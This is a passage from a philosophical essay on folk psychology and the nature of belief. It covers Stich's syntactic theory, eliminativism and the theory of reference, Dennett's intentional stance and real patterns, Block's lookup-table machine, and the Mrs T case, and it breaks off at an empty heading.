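Cases like Putnam's Twin Earth, where two exact duplicates have beliefs about different liquids, support step 2. Stich's own example is his belief that Eisenhower played golf. In a far corner of the universe, his duplicate says "Eisenhower played golf" about a different statesman. One belief could be true and the other false, so it is natural to say they have different contents. Yet the two men are alike in every internal respect and will move their bodies in the same ways.

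The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise. Some reply that everyday talk doesn't always distinguish contents so finely, and others that psychology need not restrict itself to what duplicates share. Stich admits that he offered little support for this restriction because it seemed obvious. It is plausible if psychologists want to explain bodily movements. But they may also want to explain why a thirsty woman looks for *water*, which her duplicate on Twin Earth doesn't do. Other sciences use properties that depend on surroundings and history. Economists, for instance, distinguish a banknote from a perfect forgery, even though examining the paper wouldn't tell them apart. So the restriction needs an argument, and without one the conclusion isn't established.

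### Narrow content as a way out

Fodor responded by accepting both premises and looking for a kind of content that duplicates do share. This is the narrow content described in the previous section. It depends only on what is inside the head, so it satisfies the autonomy argument.

Some philosophers complained that nobody can say what a narrow content is. The content the twins share can't be that water is wet, because the man on Twin Earth has never had a thought about water. Fodor could only suggest picking out the shared content indirectly, by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet". Stich proposes that "believes that [*p*]", with brackets, should apply to everyone who believes that *p* and to all their exact duplicates, so that both twins believe that [water is wet]. Oddly, a single belief can then be both a belief that [pots are made of aluminium] and a belief that [pots are made of molybdenum],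 but psychologists could still use the notation to state laws.

Stich's main objection is that the resulting laws would be too coarse. Suppose someone tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both come to believe it, so their beliefs have the same ordinary content and therefore the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds that would give Stich this belief would have no effect on Keller. Stich classifies states by what he calls "fat" syntax, which includes their causal links with stimuli and behaviour as well as with one another. By that standard, the two beliefs are of different types. Similarly, good and bad reasoners can have beliefs with the same content that lead them to different conclusions. Stich therefore argues that if the mind responds only to syntax, many of its laws will have no equivalent in terms of narrow content.

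Stich counts this as a win over Fodor, but the Keller example can also support the other side. If she and Stich each wanted to protect a canary from the cat, both would probably try to get the cat out of the room. Anyone who attributes the belief and the desire to both of them can predict this with a single generalization. A psychologist who uses fat syntax puts the two beliefs in different classes, and so needs either a separate law for each or another way of grouping them that doesn't rely on content. Differences in eyesight, hearing and reasoning are common, so the problem wouldn't be limited to extreme cases. Stich warns that a very fine-grained version of narrow content might apply only to exact duplicates. Fat syntax runs a similar risk unless psychologists relax the standard for "the same pattern of causes", and he doesn't say how far.

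### Whether syntax can manage without content

Crane argues that Stich has no right to speak of syntax once he has given up content. A brain state has many internal properties, including chemical ones, and most of them aren't syntactic. Fodor can say which ones are: if Alf believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, the syntactic properties of those beliefs are the ones that enable them to make him leave the egg alone. But this answer depends on what the beliefs are about, so Crane thinks Stich must either use it and hope to remove the content later, or start afresh and ignore folk psychology.

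If Stich borrows it, he has trouble classifying behaviour. A person can greet a friend by waving, by saying "hi", or by punching him playfully on the arm. These movements have little in common physically, but according to Crane they are all greetings because the states that cause them share some content. A theory that matches the successes of folk psychology has to group such actions together, and Stich cannot do so without content. He had admitted that psychologists might not yet have the right vocabulary for describing behaviour.

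Crane thinks that a fresh definition of "syntax" would end up covering any causal structure at all. He compares the brain to a railway network. One could call a train "well-formed" if it has an engine and at least one carriage, and treat the timetable as a set of rules for how trains interact. The network would then have a syntax, which is absurd.

The railway comparison isn't entirely fair. In the umbrella machine, CLOUD interacts with IF CLOUD THEN RAIN because the first formula occurs inside the second, and the same rule would apply to any other pair related in that way. The 16.05 from Cambridge doesn't set off another train by matching one of its carriages. So we can distinguish syntactic systems from other causal systems without mentioning meaning. The objection about behaviour is harder to answer. A purely syntactic psychology seems likely to miss regularities that people can easily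 state in terms of content, as in the case of Keller and the cat.

Frances Egan gives a further reason for keeping content, which Stich discusses at length in *Replies to Critics*. She agrees with him that the laws at the core of a computational theory needn't mention content. But psychologists usually start with a question such as how people see depth, and a purely formal description of a mechanism doesn't answer it. They also have to specify that certain states of the mechanism stand for light and others for distance. Otherwise, Marr's theory would describe operations on arrays of numbers, with no indication that they had anything to do with vision.

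Stich answers that there may be more than one kind of content. The content of a state in the visual system depends on which features of the surroundings it tracks, and this content may be quite different from the content people attribute to one another's beliefs. If the two do differ, as seems likely, Egan has shown that computational psychology needs some kind of content, but not that it needs the kind found in folk psychology.

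### Why a mistaken theory doesn't abolish beliefs

Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish four claims that defenders of the replacement view tend to make together:

- "Belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory, folk psychology.
- That theory is seriously mistaken.
- A mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs and desires.
- Beliefs and desires do not exist.

Even the claim that folk psychology is a theory is less clear than it looks. "Folk psychology" sometimes means whatever in people's heads lets them predict one another, and sometimes the view of the mind implicit in how they talk. On some accounts, what people have in their heads contains no claims and might be more like instructions for tying shoes, which may be useful but can't be true or false.

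The inference that beliefs and desires don't exist if no science recognises them is also doubtful. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes this point with tables and chairs, which exist even though no science recognises them. But on the argument that Jones and colleagues gave for Fodor, beliefs, unlike furniture, need a science to recognise them.

Stich eventually gave up the inference from "folk psychology is mistaken" to "there are no beliefs". In *Replies to Critics*, he credits William Lycan with pointing out that the conclusion doesn't follow without an assumption about how words refer to things. On a description theory of reference, "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what people say about beliefs, so if people are badly wrong about beliefs, the word refers to nothing. On a causal-historical theory, it refers to whatever has the right causal connection with people's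 use of the word, even if most of their opinions about that thing are false. For example, stars exist even though ancient astronomers wrongly thought they were fixed to a sphere that turned around the Earth every day.

This uncertainty was present from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes an early debate about Richard Rorty's views on sensations. According to the article that introduced the phrase "eliminative materialism", Rorty meant that talk about sensations denotes brain states, much as talk about Zeus's thunderbolts supposedly denotes electrical discharges. But if sensations are brain states, it is hard to see how this view eliminates them.

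It might seem that philosophers need only find the correct theory of reference and apply it to "belief". Stich once drew the conclusion that if no single theory is correct, there is no single answer to whether beliefs exist. Frank Jackson pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to Venus and the big bang. Stich now thinks that reference can't settle such questions at all. He and Michael Bishop argued in 1998 that anyone who uses a theory of reference in this way also needs a principle of the form:

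If nothing stands in relation *R* to the word "*F*", then there are no *F*s.

This principle is false for many relations between words and things. Suppose *R* holds between a word and anything that speakers have pointed to while using it. Nobody has pointed to a neutrino, yet neutrinos exist. A philosopher would have to show that the principle holds for the relation her theory describes, and Stich says nobody has any idea how to do that.

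In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Jackson (2009) still defends a link between the two questions. According to Stich, Jackson thinks the right theory of reference is the one that explains how people use words to make their thoughts public. Stich replies that he can go through the whole argument about beliefs silently. Jackson explains the reference of public words by the content of thoughts, so he would still have to explain what a silent thought about beliefs is about.

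Stich's retraction seems right. It shows that counting the errors of folk psychology can't prove that beliefs don't exist, though it doesn't show that they do. Scientists didn't need a theory of reference to give up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, and keep atoms, even though early ideas about atoms were badly wrong too.

Stich also changed his mind about psychology. In 1983 he assumed, naively as he later said, that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. He now grants that flourishing research on biases in judgement, on how children come to understand minds, and on autism seems to use beliefs, desires and their ordinary content. But he cautions that philosophers haven't examined these theories closely enough to be sure that their notion of content is the everyday one. He is also puzzled that using such a vague notion does so little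 harm. He likes Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that researchers treat beliefs as parts of a simplified model. Scientists in other fields often use models without settling exactly which features match the real thing.

### What remains of each kind of identification

If Churchland is right, the identity view is false and science will not keep the belief-desire principle. People might still use folk psychology, partly because, as Churchland says, old ways die hard. A sentence that is only a shadow of a brain state could also help a neighbour decide whether to offer a woman a lift. But we would have to give up the claim that her belief caused her to take the umbrella.

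Stich's syntactic theory is easier to reconcile with the existence of beliefs. Psychologists would stop stating laws in terms of content, but the woman's belief that it will rain might still be an inner state with a formula. Stich says that his official thesis never implied that beliefs don't exist, or even that folk psychology is far from true. The identity view could then be true of particular beliefs even if science dropped the generalisations about them. His later remarks suggest almost the opposite. The generalisations seem to survive in several branches of psychology, although nobody has shown that the beliefs they mention are computational states.

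## Beliefs and desires as patterns in the behaviour of a whole agent

The levels view holds that beliefs and desires are real states of the whole agent, and that no separate part of the agent has to correspond to each of them. Fodor and Churchland disagree about whether beliefs exist, but both think that what scientists find inside the head will settle the matter, which the levels view denies. Mellor had already suggested such a view when he remarked that a car's acceleration is not the opening of its carburettor. Daniel Dennett did the most to develop it, starting from the problem of how to play chess against a machine.

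### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three ways a human player could predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, she works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the current through its circuits. This would work in principle but requires an impossible amount of calculation. In the design stance, she ignores what the machine is made of and follows the instructions in its program, assuming that every part works as designed. But by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance, in which she asks what the machine is trying to achieve, what information it has about the board, and which move would be most rational given both.

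Each step away from physics makes prediction easier and riskier. Predictions from the design stance fail if a part breaks, and predictions from the intentional stance also fail if the program is poorly designed. The intentional stance rarely predicts a single move, but it may narrow the legal moves to half a dozen worth considering.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to apply the method to people. The predictor first works out which beliefs a person ought to have, given where she is and what she has seen, and which desires she ought to have, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The neighbour needs to know only that the woman is standing at the window with her eyes open and that people dislike getting soaked. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly mention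 true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

Dennett then claims that this is all there is to having beliefs:

An agent believes that *p* if and only if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of the agent's behaviour, and the most predictive interpretation of the agent includes the belief that *p*.

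Unlike Fodor's definition, this one doesn't mention an inner representation. It also doesn't mention what *S* is made of, so a language model could in principle satisfy it.

The main argument for the view is that attributing beliefs and desires to people is a powerful way to predict what they will do. Dennett imagines someone overhearing Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and say, "You're coming home early? Within the hour? And bringing the boss to dinner?" She then asks the caller to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian making the same prediction from physics would have to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The eavesdropper can make the prediction without knowing any of this, or what is happening in anyone's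 brain.

This shows that people can attribute beliefs successfully without knowing the mechanism, but not that the mechanism contains no beliefs. People can also tell when an alarm clock will go off without knowing how it works, even though a part inside it makes the noise.

### Why the reduction takes two steps

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett distinguishes folk psychology from two fields that are more scientific. One is intentional system theory, which, like decision theory and game theory, is an abstract account of what rational agents with given beliefs and desires would do. The other is sub-personal cognitive psychology, which studies the internal mechanisms. *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennett's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (Hoffman, 2003) summarises Dennett's plan as a reduction in two stages, from folk psychology to the abstract theory and then to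 the mechanisms.

Folk psychology can't be matched to brain mechanisms in a single step, because different mechanisms can produce the same agent. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of lecture notes, outlines Dennett's example of Mary, Ruth and Sally. Mary is a person, Ruth has the same design, and Sally has a different one, but all three are the same intentional system and so have the same beliefs. A psychologist who identified Mary's belief about the rain with something in her mechanism might be right about Ruth but would be wrong about Sally. Only the abstract theory of intentional systems describes what all three share, so folk psychology has to be tidied into that theory before anyone asks how a particular brain fits it.

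The abstract theory can't be a complete account either, because it takes intelligence for granted. Dennett is confident that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, over nine hundred would answer thirty-five. But the prediction would be just as safe for Martians who could talk to us, so we can't learn from its success how human beings do arithmetic. Dennett compares assuming intelligence to taking out a loan. A theorist who calls a brain event a "message" assumes that something in the brain can understand it, and she must eventually repay the loan by explaining that understanding. Dennett proposes dividing whatever understands the message into a team of less intelligent parts, and dividing those again until no part needs any intelligence.

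If the plan works, it will explain why a brain behaves roughly as a rational agent would, but it won't necessarily match each belief to a brain state. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) says that a rule of thought need not be written in the head, just as the principles of aerodynamics are not written in a bird's wing. Hoffman, who wanted to build robots that people could work with, complains that the essay doesn't explain how to carry out either reduction. The complaint is reasonable, and it means that the plan describes what a successful explanation would look like but doesn't yet supply one.

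### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, thinks that Dennett had the right view in his first book (1969) and then abandoned it. The book distinguished the level of people and their activities from the level of brains and nervous systems. On Hornsby's reading, an explanation of what a person does can't be restated at the lower level.

Suppose a man boards a bus because he thinks it goes to Westminster. We know what difference the thought makes, since he would have boarded a different bus if he had thought that bus went there instead. Hornsby sees no further puzzle about how a thought can make a difference. Physicists can explain a gas's pressure and volume again in terms of its molecules, but she thinks nothing similar will be done for persons, because an explanation that shows an action to be reasonable has to mention the person who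 has the reasons. Neuroscientists can still explain how people are able to move their arms or understand speech, abilities we take for granted when we explain why the man boarded the bus.

Hornsby poses a dilemma for philosophers who say that an event in the brain causes a hand movement. If a bit of brain moves the hand directly, it does so from a mysterious distance. If it moves the hand by moving something else first, it would have to know how that works, and bits of brain don't know anything. But this assumes that a bit of brain must move a hand the way a person moves a stone with a stick. Causes don't always work that way, since a spark starts an engine without knowing how engines work. Hornsby's claim that giving someone's reasons is a different job from tracing the causes of a muscle contraction is more plausible and doesn't depend on the dilemma.

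She objects that Dennett's later work gives persons no special place. He takes the same stance towards people, thermostats and the "team members" inside a brain, so she thinks that on his account people only behave *as if* they had beliefs. Dennett insists that people are believers in the fullest sense, but he does apply the same test to all three.

### Silence about the mechanism

Other philosophers agree that folk psychology can survive almost any discovery about the brain, but think that beliefs are inner causes. Frances Egan defends this position, which she calls minimalism, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. When people say that a woman gave up smoking because she thought it was harming her, they seem to mean "because" in the same sense as when they say a fire started because the wiring overloaded. But they make no claim about how the brain realises the belief. Children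 can competently attribute beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. Adults who disagree about whether minds are brains or souls still agree about what people believe.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whom Egan counts as allies, are functionalists. They hold that "she believes it will rain" is true if some state of hers plays the right causal role. In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith (2005) reports Jackson's comment that these claims about what is inside people are in some respects quite strong but also very safe, because behaviour provides rich evidence for them. Jackson and Pettit's position is between that of Dennett, who requires only successful prediction, and that of Fodor, who requires an inner sentence as well as the right causal role.

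Dennett and Egan differ less than they seem to, because both say that beliefs are causes. Dennett's example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. The best explanation of the crowd mentions the belief that the sign produces, and Dennett thinks that this is enough to make the belief a cause. Egan also requires that the belief be a state inside the person.

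Bogdan argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that folk psychology works because it ignores the mind's architecture. People can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whether or not he puts the thought into words. The grammar of such reports does not match divisions in the mind either. People say "she saw the boat" and "she saw that it was a boat" without supposing that she has separate visual systems for objects and facts. Folk psychology does best with open-ended thinking, where cognitive scientists have struggled. Bogdan suggests that this is because ordinary people attend to what a thinker uses representations for, while scientists study how the mind produces them.

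However, a method can depend on the mind's architecture even if it includes no claims about it. On the simulation account, the neighbour needs no opinion about how minds work, but his method relies on the woman's mind being like his. Without such an opinion, he would have no warning that the method might fail on a creature with a very different mind.

### A model instead of a theory

Godfrey-Smith thinks that people who argue about what folk psychology is committed to mistakenly treat it as a theory, when it is a model. A theory makes claims about the world, whereas a model, in his sense, is an imaginary structure that people can compare with the world in various ways. Biologists, for example, have simplified models of natural selection in which a single gene varies. One scientist might use such a model only to get predictions, while another might take it to describe the underlying process.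 Godfrey-Smith calls these different "construals" of the same model.

Folk psychology has a model in which perceptions, memories and goals lead to action. A driver on the freeway uses it to guess whether the man in front wants to turn left, without caring what is happening in that man's head. A jury uses it to decide whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the gun, which is a question about inner causes. Dennett's, Jackson and Pettit's, Fodor's and Stich's views correspond, in that order, to increasingly strong interpretations of this model. Godfrey-Smith answers "Nothing" when philosophers ask what folk psychology is committed to, because the model doesn't require any of these interpretations.

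If folk psychology is a model, many everyday attributions have no definite truth conditions. Godfrey-Smith discusses an American marine who joined up in the autumn of 2002 and asked to leave the following April because he didn't want to kill people. People who ask "What was he thinking when he joined?" may at first loosely want a story that makes sense of him, and then want to know what actually went through his head. Godfrey-Smith's view describes this shift well, but it doesn't establish whether anything in the marine would make an answer to the second, stronger question true.

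Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, treats belief-desire psychology as a "phenomenological" model, which describes how a system behaves without describing the mechanism responsible. Engineers get better predictions by modelling water in pipes as a continuous fluid, although they know that it consists of molecules. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations predict the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre, but the two scientists insisted that the equations didn't explain it. Such models also help researchers find mechanisms, because they describe what a mechanism has to do. Unlike Egan, Hochstein accepts the consequence that beliefs are not the inner causes scientists look for. His view gives folk psychology a secure place in science, but it gives up much of the claim that folk psychology explains why people act.

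### Whether any predictable thing has beliefs

Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no predictive power. The lectern appears to meet his test, because if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would stay put, as lecterns do. He replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, whereas we often couldn't predict people or chess computers at all without the intentional stance.

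Dennett grants thermostats a very poor sort of belief. A thermostat's state is "about" the temperature only because of what it is connected to. If an engineer attached the same device to a water tank, the state would be about the water level. Dennett then imagines adding eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. So a device needs complex internal workings to have a rich set of beliefs, although the definition of belief doesn't mention them.

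The reply about the lectern raises another difficulty. If a thing has beliefs because we need the intentional stance to predict it, then cleverer observers might not need the stance, and for them we would have no beliefs. Dennett considers Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

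In *Real Patterns*, Dennett makes "real" more precise by using data compression. A picture of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form regular black bars, a sender can transmit a short rule instead. If printing errors have flipped nine of the dots, she can list their positions at about 10 bits each, and the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. In general, if errors flip a fraction *q* of the dots at random, the best code needs about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits plus the rule, where

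*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

With a quarter of the dots flipped, the description takes about 730 bits, so there is still a pattern. The pattern is gone when half of them are flipped, because the description then takes 900 bits, as many as the dot-by-dot list. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. So whether we have beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the Martians are.

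Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Every cell is visible, so an observer who applies the rule can predict the grid's whole future perfectly. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of moving shapes on the grid, using perhaps ten trillion cells. An observer who recognised this could predict the grid by looking for white's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, though she might be wrong because the program might play badly.

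The barred pictures also illustrate how Dennett differs from Fodor. A program can produce them by printing perfect bars and then adding errors. It can also start from blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpen the contrast until bars emerge, although no step specified them. Fodor thinks folk psychology is a blurred view of something neat inside the head. Dennett thinks the neatness may appear only in the result, partly because people have to put their states of mind into separate words. Both processes are possible, and we can't infer from the success of folk psychology which one produced the neatness.

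Observers still have some choice about which beliefs to attribute. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella, differently. Each predicts her behaviour well over the years and attributes the failures to noise, but they disagree about particular cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett says that no further fact need settle which of them has described her real beliefs. In his view, the same behaviour can contain two real patterns, and the choice between them is practical. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. This test would rule out interpretations that themselves supply most of the order, but Brown's and Jones's might both pass.

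### A lookup table that imitates a person

The compression test places no condition on how a system produces its behaviour. Ned Block's 1981 example of a conversation machine shows why that may matter. Suppose programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation of a certain length that the woman with the umbrella might have. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It answers just as she would, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

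Nobody could build this machine, because even if the other speaker can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each of twenty turns, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any machine that could talk like the woman would need a more efficient way to produce its answers. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of the right kind of internal workings, as the thermostat example suggested. But Dennett offered an account of what belief *is*, and a machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to that account.

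By the compression test, the table has beliefs. The description "She thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry" predicts the table's answers as well as it predicts the woman's, and it is much shorter than the list. A defender of Dennett could accept this and say that we are reluctant to agree because we picture a large filing cabinet, when the table would be bigger than a planet. This reply is consistent, but few people would find it convincing. The pattern exists because the programmers worked out what the woman would say, so it seems to be evidence of her beliefs and their intelligence rather than of any beliefs the table has.

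Egan's view gives a better answer. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists control its limbs and speech organs remotely. Folk psychology would predict the robot's behaviour well, but the robot's own beliefs don't cause what it does. She compares the robot to a killer under a hypnotist's control, whom a court wouldn't convict of murder. She requires that no outside agent be manipulating the subject's movements and speech. This condition alone doesn't exclude the table, since its programmers may have died years ago. But she also requires inner states that play the roles folk psychology describes, and the table seems to have none. If someone changes the woman's mind about the rain, she will answer differently when asked about the weather, the umbrella and the washing on the line. In the table, these answers are separate entries, so an engineer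 could change the one about the weather without affecting the others.

This reply makes the levels view less independent of psychology, because a discovery about someone's internal workings could now show that she has no beliefs. The change is small, since a single state with many effects needn't be a sentence or occupy its own place in the brain, and nobody seriously expects to find that people are lookup tables. Dennett's definition needs this addition, which brings his view much closer to Egan's.

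### Unusual cases and evidence against the view

The versions of the levels view differ on people who don't fit the rational pattern. When someone deceives himself or seems to believe contradictory things, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. He compares such a person to a partly melted audio amplifier, for which no wiring diagram is correct. On his view, if a woman insists that the rain is meant for her but goes about her day as usual, it may be neither true that she believes it nor true that she doesn't, and a brain scan couldn't settle the question. Jackson, Pettit and Egan can say that she does believe it if one of her inner states still plays enough of the role of that belief. Hornsby would say that explanation by reasons no longer works here, and that scientists can then ask what has happened to the abilities it relied on. Hochstein expects the model to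 fail outside a limited range of conditions, as phenomenological models often do, and doesn't think this is a reason to discard it.

Discoveries about the brain could count against Dennett's version. Suppose researchers found a brain state that ordinary believers share with the woman who thinks the rain is meant for her, and that altering it changed what she said and did about the rain, but little else. This would support Fodor's view, or at least Egan's, because it would give us good reason to say that she had believed this all along, even though her behaviour had left the question open.

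Churchland would gain support if neuroscientists found a way of describing people that predicted their behaviour better than folk psychology and was about as easy to use. Dennett admits that this could happen, but he points out that greater accuracy isn't enough. A description of every neuron would predict more, but ordinary people couldn't use it. The pattern view would also lose support if knowing people's beliefs and desires added little to predictions based on their habits and situation. Hutto suspects this is true of drivers at red lights.

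Dennett's version is harder to test on the unusual cases themselves. If folk psychology yields a clear answer about someone, he can count that as success, and if it doesn't, he can say there was no fact to find. To make this a testable prediction, a defender would have to say in advance which kinds of irrationality destroy the pattern, and how much of each it takes. Otherwise she can attribute any failure to noise, as Brown and Jones do with Ella.

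## The argument that folk psychology fits only normal cases

Philosophers who disagree about what beliefs are often agree that folk psychology works best on people who are sane, healthy and much like whoever is interpreting them. The normal-cases argument turns this into a reason for preferring computational psychology everywhere else. In full, it runs:

1. People who attribute beliefs and desires to someone presume that she is rational, that her mind is working properly, or that it is like their own.
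2. In unusual cases this presumption is false.
3. When it is false, their attributions lead to wrong predictions, or no attribution seems right.
4. A computational model of a mind doesn't need the presumption.
5. So computational psychology is the better guide to unusual cases.

The argument combines claims from several sources. Dennett and Stich each defend a version of premise 1 and something close to premise 3. Premise 2 looks like a definition of "unusual", which causes problems later. On premise 4, Egan (1989) attributes to Stich the claim that a purely syntactic psychology can cover more generalisations than one that uses content. Boyer (2021), in *Detecting Mental Disorder*, writes that the most precise models of delusions rely on neuroscience that is quite unlike everyday thinking about minds.

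### Measuring others against reason

Dennett's version of the presumption is that the other agent is rational, and he thinks attributing beliefs and desires is useless without it. If a mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right one, we expect it to go right. But if the mouse could believe that there is a cat on the left and that it had better not go left, and still go left, knowing its beliefs wouldn't help us predict what it will do. When we take the intentional stance, we also presume that nothing in the mouse or machine is broken.

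In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett describes what people do when their predictions fail. They first suppose that the other person didn't hear, or doesn't know English, or wants something unexpected. Only later do they doubt his rationality. Suppose he draws the obvious conclusion from "if P then Q" and "P" when the subject is money, but not when it is his health. A predictor then has to drop the general rule and keep a separate list of inferences for each subject. As the exceptions pile up, she can no longer count on his beliefs, desires and actions fitting together. In the end she gives up the presumption and relies on patterns she has noticed in his responses. Dennett counts this as a kind of design stance, and says that people sometimes take it towards those they regard as insane. His example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. (Presumably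 the attendant gets him to eat by telling him not to.)

### Mrs T, and measuring others against oneself

Stich thinks that people measure one another against themselves. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he offers roughly this analysis:

*S* believes that *p* if and only if *S* is in a belief state similar to the one that would normally underlie my own sincere utterance of "*p*".

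Here "my" refers to whoever is making the attribution. Two belief states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to, and which matters most depends on the conversation. Stich compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba. The answer is Canada if the speakers have been discussing climate, and Cuba if they have been discussing politics.

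His main evidence is the case of Mrs T, from the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. She was a real woman who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting, and later who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, she could still answer at once that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. When someone asked whether she herself had died, she said she didn't remember what that was.

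Stich asks readers to assume that Mrs. T had lost only memories and could still reason normally. Nearly everyone he consulted said that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. This is awkward for a theory that classifies beliefs only by their potential causes and effects. If a doctor could restore her other memories, her one remaining sentence about McKinley would interact with them as it always had, so under that theory it is still the same belief. Stich concludes that when people ordinarily attribute a belief to someone, they also take into account the person's related beliefs, and that Mrs. T did not stop believing that McKinley was assassinated on any particular day.

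Stich then imagines an experiment in which Mrs T sees her husband apparently suffering electric shocks. The experimenter tells her that a red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one will stop them if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she presses it because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. His analysis explains why the verdict about her belief changes, because the interview draws attention to what she has forgotten, while the buttons draw attention to how she acts.

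A visitor might explain both scenes more simply by saying that Mrs T remembers the words and knows that they are true. People distinguish between believing what a sentence says and believing that the sentence, whatever it means, is true. So we may still be able to describe Mrs T in the terms of folk psychology, if we do it more carefully.

Stich's other cases involve minds that may be working well. His eight-year-old son says that E = mc², but knows almost no physics. Quiz show producers who want a question that a child like him can't answer would reject this one because he knows it, but if they needed someone to solve a problem with the equation, they would say he doesn't. Future scientists with a strange new theory of hydrogen might say that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Most people want to answer both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share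 our belief about the explosion. A dog barking up a tree seems to believe that there is a squirrel in it, until someone points out that the dog would treat a squirrel-scented machine the same way.

The hardest cases are beliefs that seem absurd. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer people believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. Stich says that to attribute this belief, I have to imagine sincerely saying such a thing myself. I can imagine that my reasoning has broken down, or that most of my related beliefs are different. Either way, the person I am imagining is so unlike me that I hesitate to describe any of the relevant beliefs in my own words, including the one about the cucumber. Stich reports the same difficulty with a patient who insists that he is Jesus Christ and also a heap of dung. Stich isn't surprised that folk psychology gives contradictory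 answers here, since it developed for everyday dealings in which such people are rare.

But Stich also describes a remedy. Students who suspect that Bishop Berkeley was mad, because he thought tables were made of ideas, usually change their minds once they learn his arguments. Anthropologists can use people's own terms for their beliefs and explain at length how those beliefs fit together and guide what they do. This takes much more work than ordinary attribution, but it isn't computational psychology. More information about what people believe may be the better guide when their minds work normally but their beliefs are unfamiliar.

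### Simulating someone different

Simulation gives another reason to expect folk psychology to work less well in unusual cases, because it relies on a likeness between two minds. Morton describes a driver who sees a deer run out in front of the car ahead. She expects the other driver to brake and swerve, because she would. If she knows that he hates deer more than he loves his car, her simulation must replace her own wish to avoid a collision with a wish for one. Morton thinks most real simulations need some adjustment like this, and people make small ones easily. But each adjustment requires knowing how the other person differs from oneself. People are unlikely to know this about a stranger with a rare brain injury, and a language model may differ from them in ways that no adjustment could capture.

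### Churchland's list

Paul Churchland's complaint that folk psychology leaves much of mental life unexplained gives the normal-cases argument limited support, because only one of his examples, mental illness, is clearly an unusual case. The others are creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, hitting a moving car with a snowball, visual illusions, memory and learning. Everybody sleeps, and most healthy people see the same illusions.

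Churchland's list suggests instead that folk psychology can tell us why people do things and how they reach their conclusions, but little about the capacities that make this possible. Mrs T's family could say that she had forgotten where she left her knitting, but not why she forgot recent events first. According to Boyer, people everywhere seem to think of memory as a store from which things leak. That is a poor account of forgetting in healthy people too. So the list is a reason to want computational psychology for normal minds as much as for unusual ones.

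### Mistakes that anyone might make

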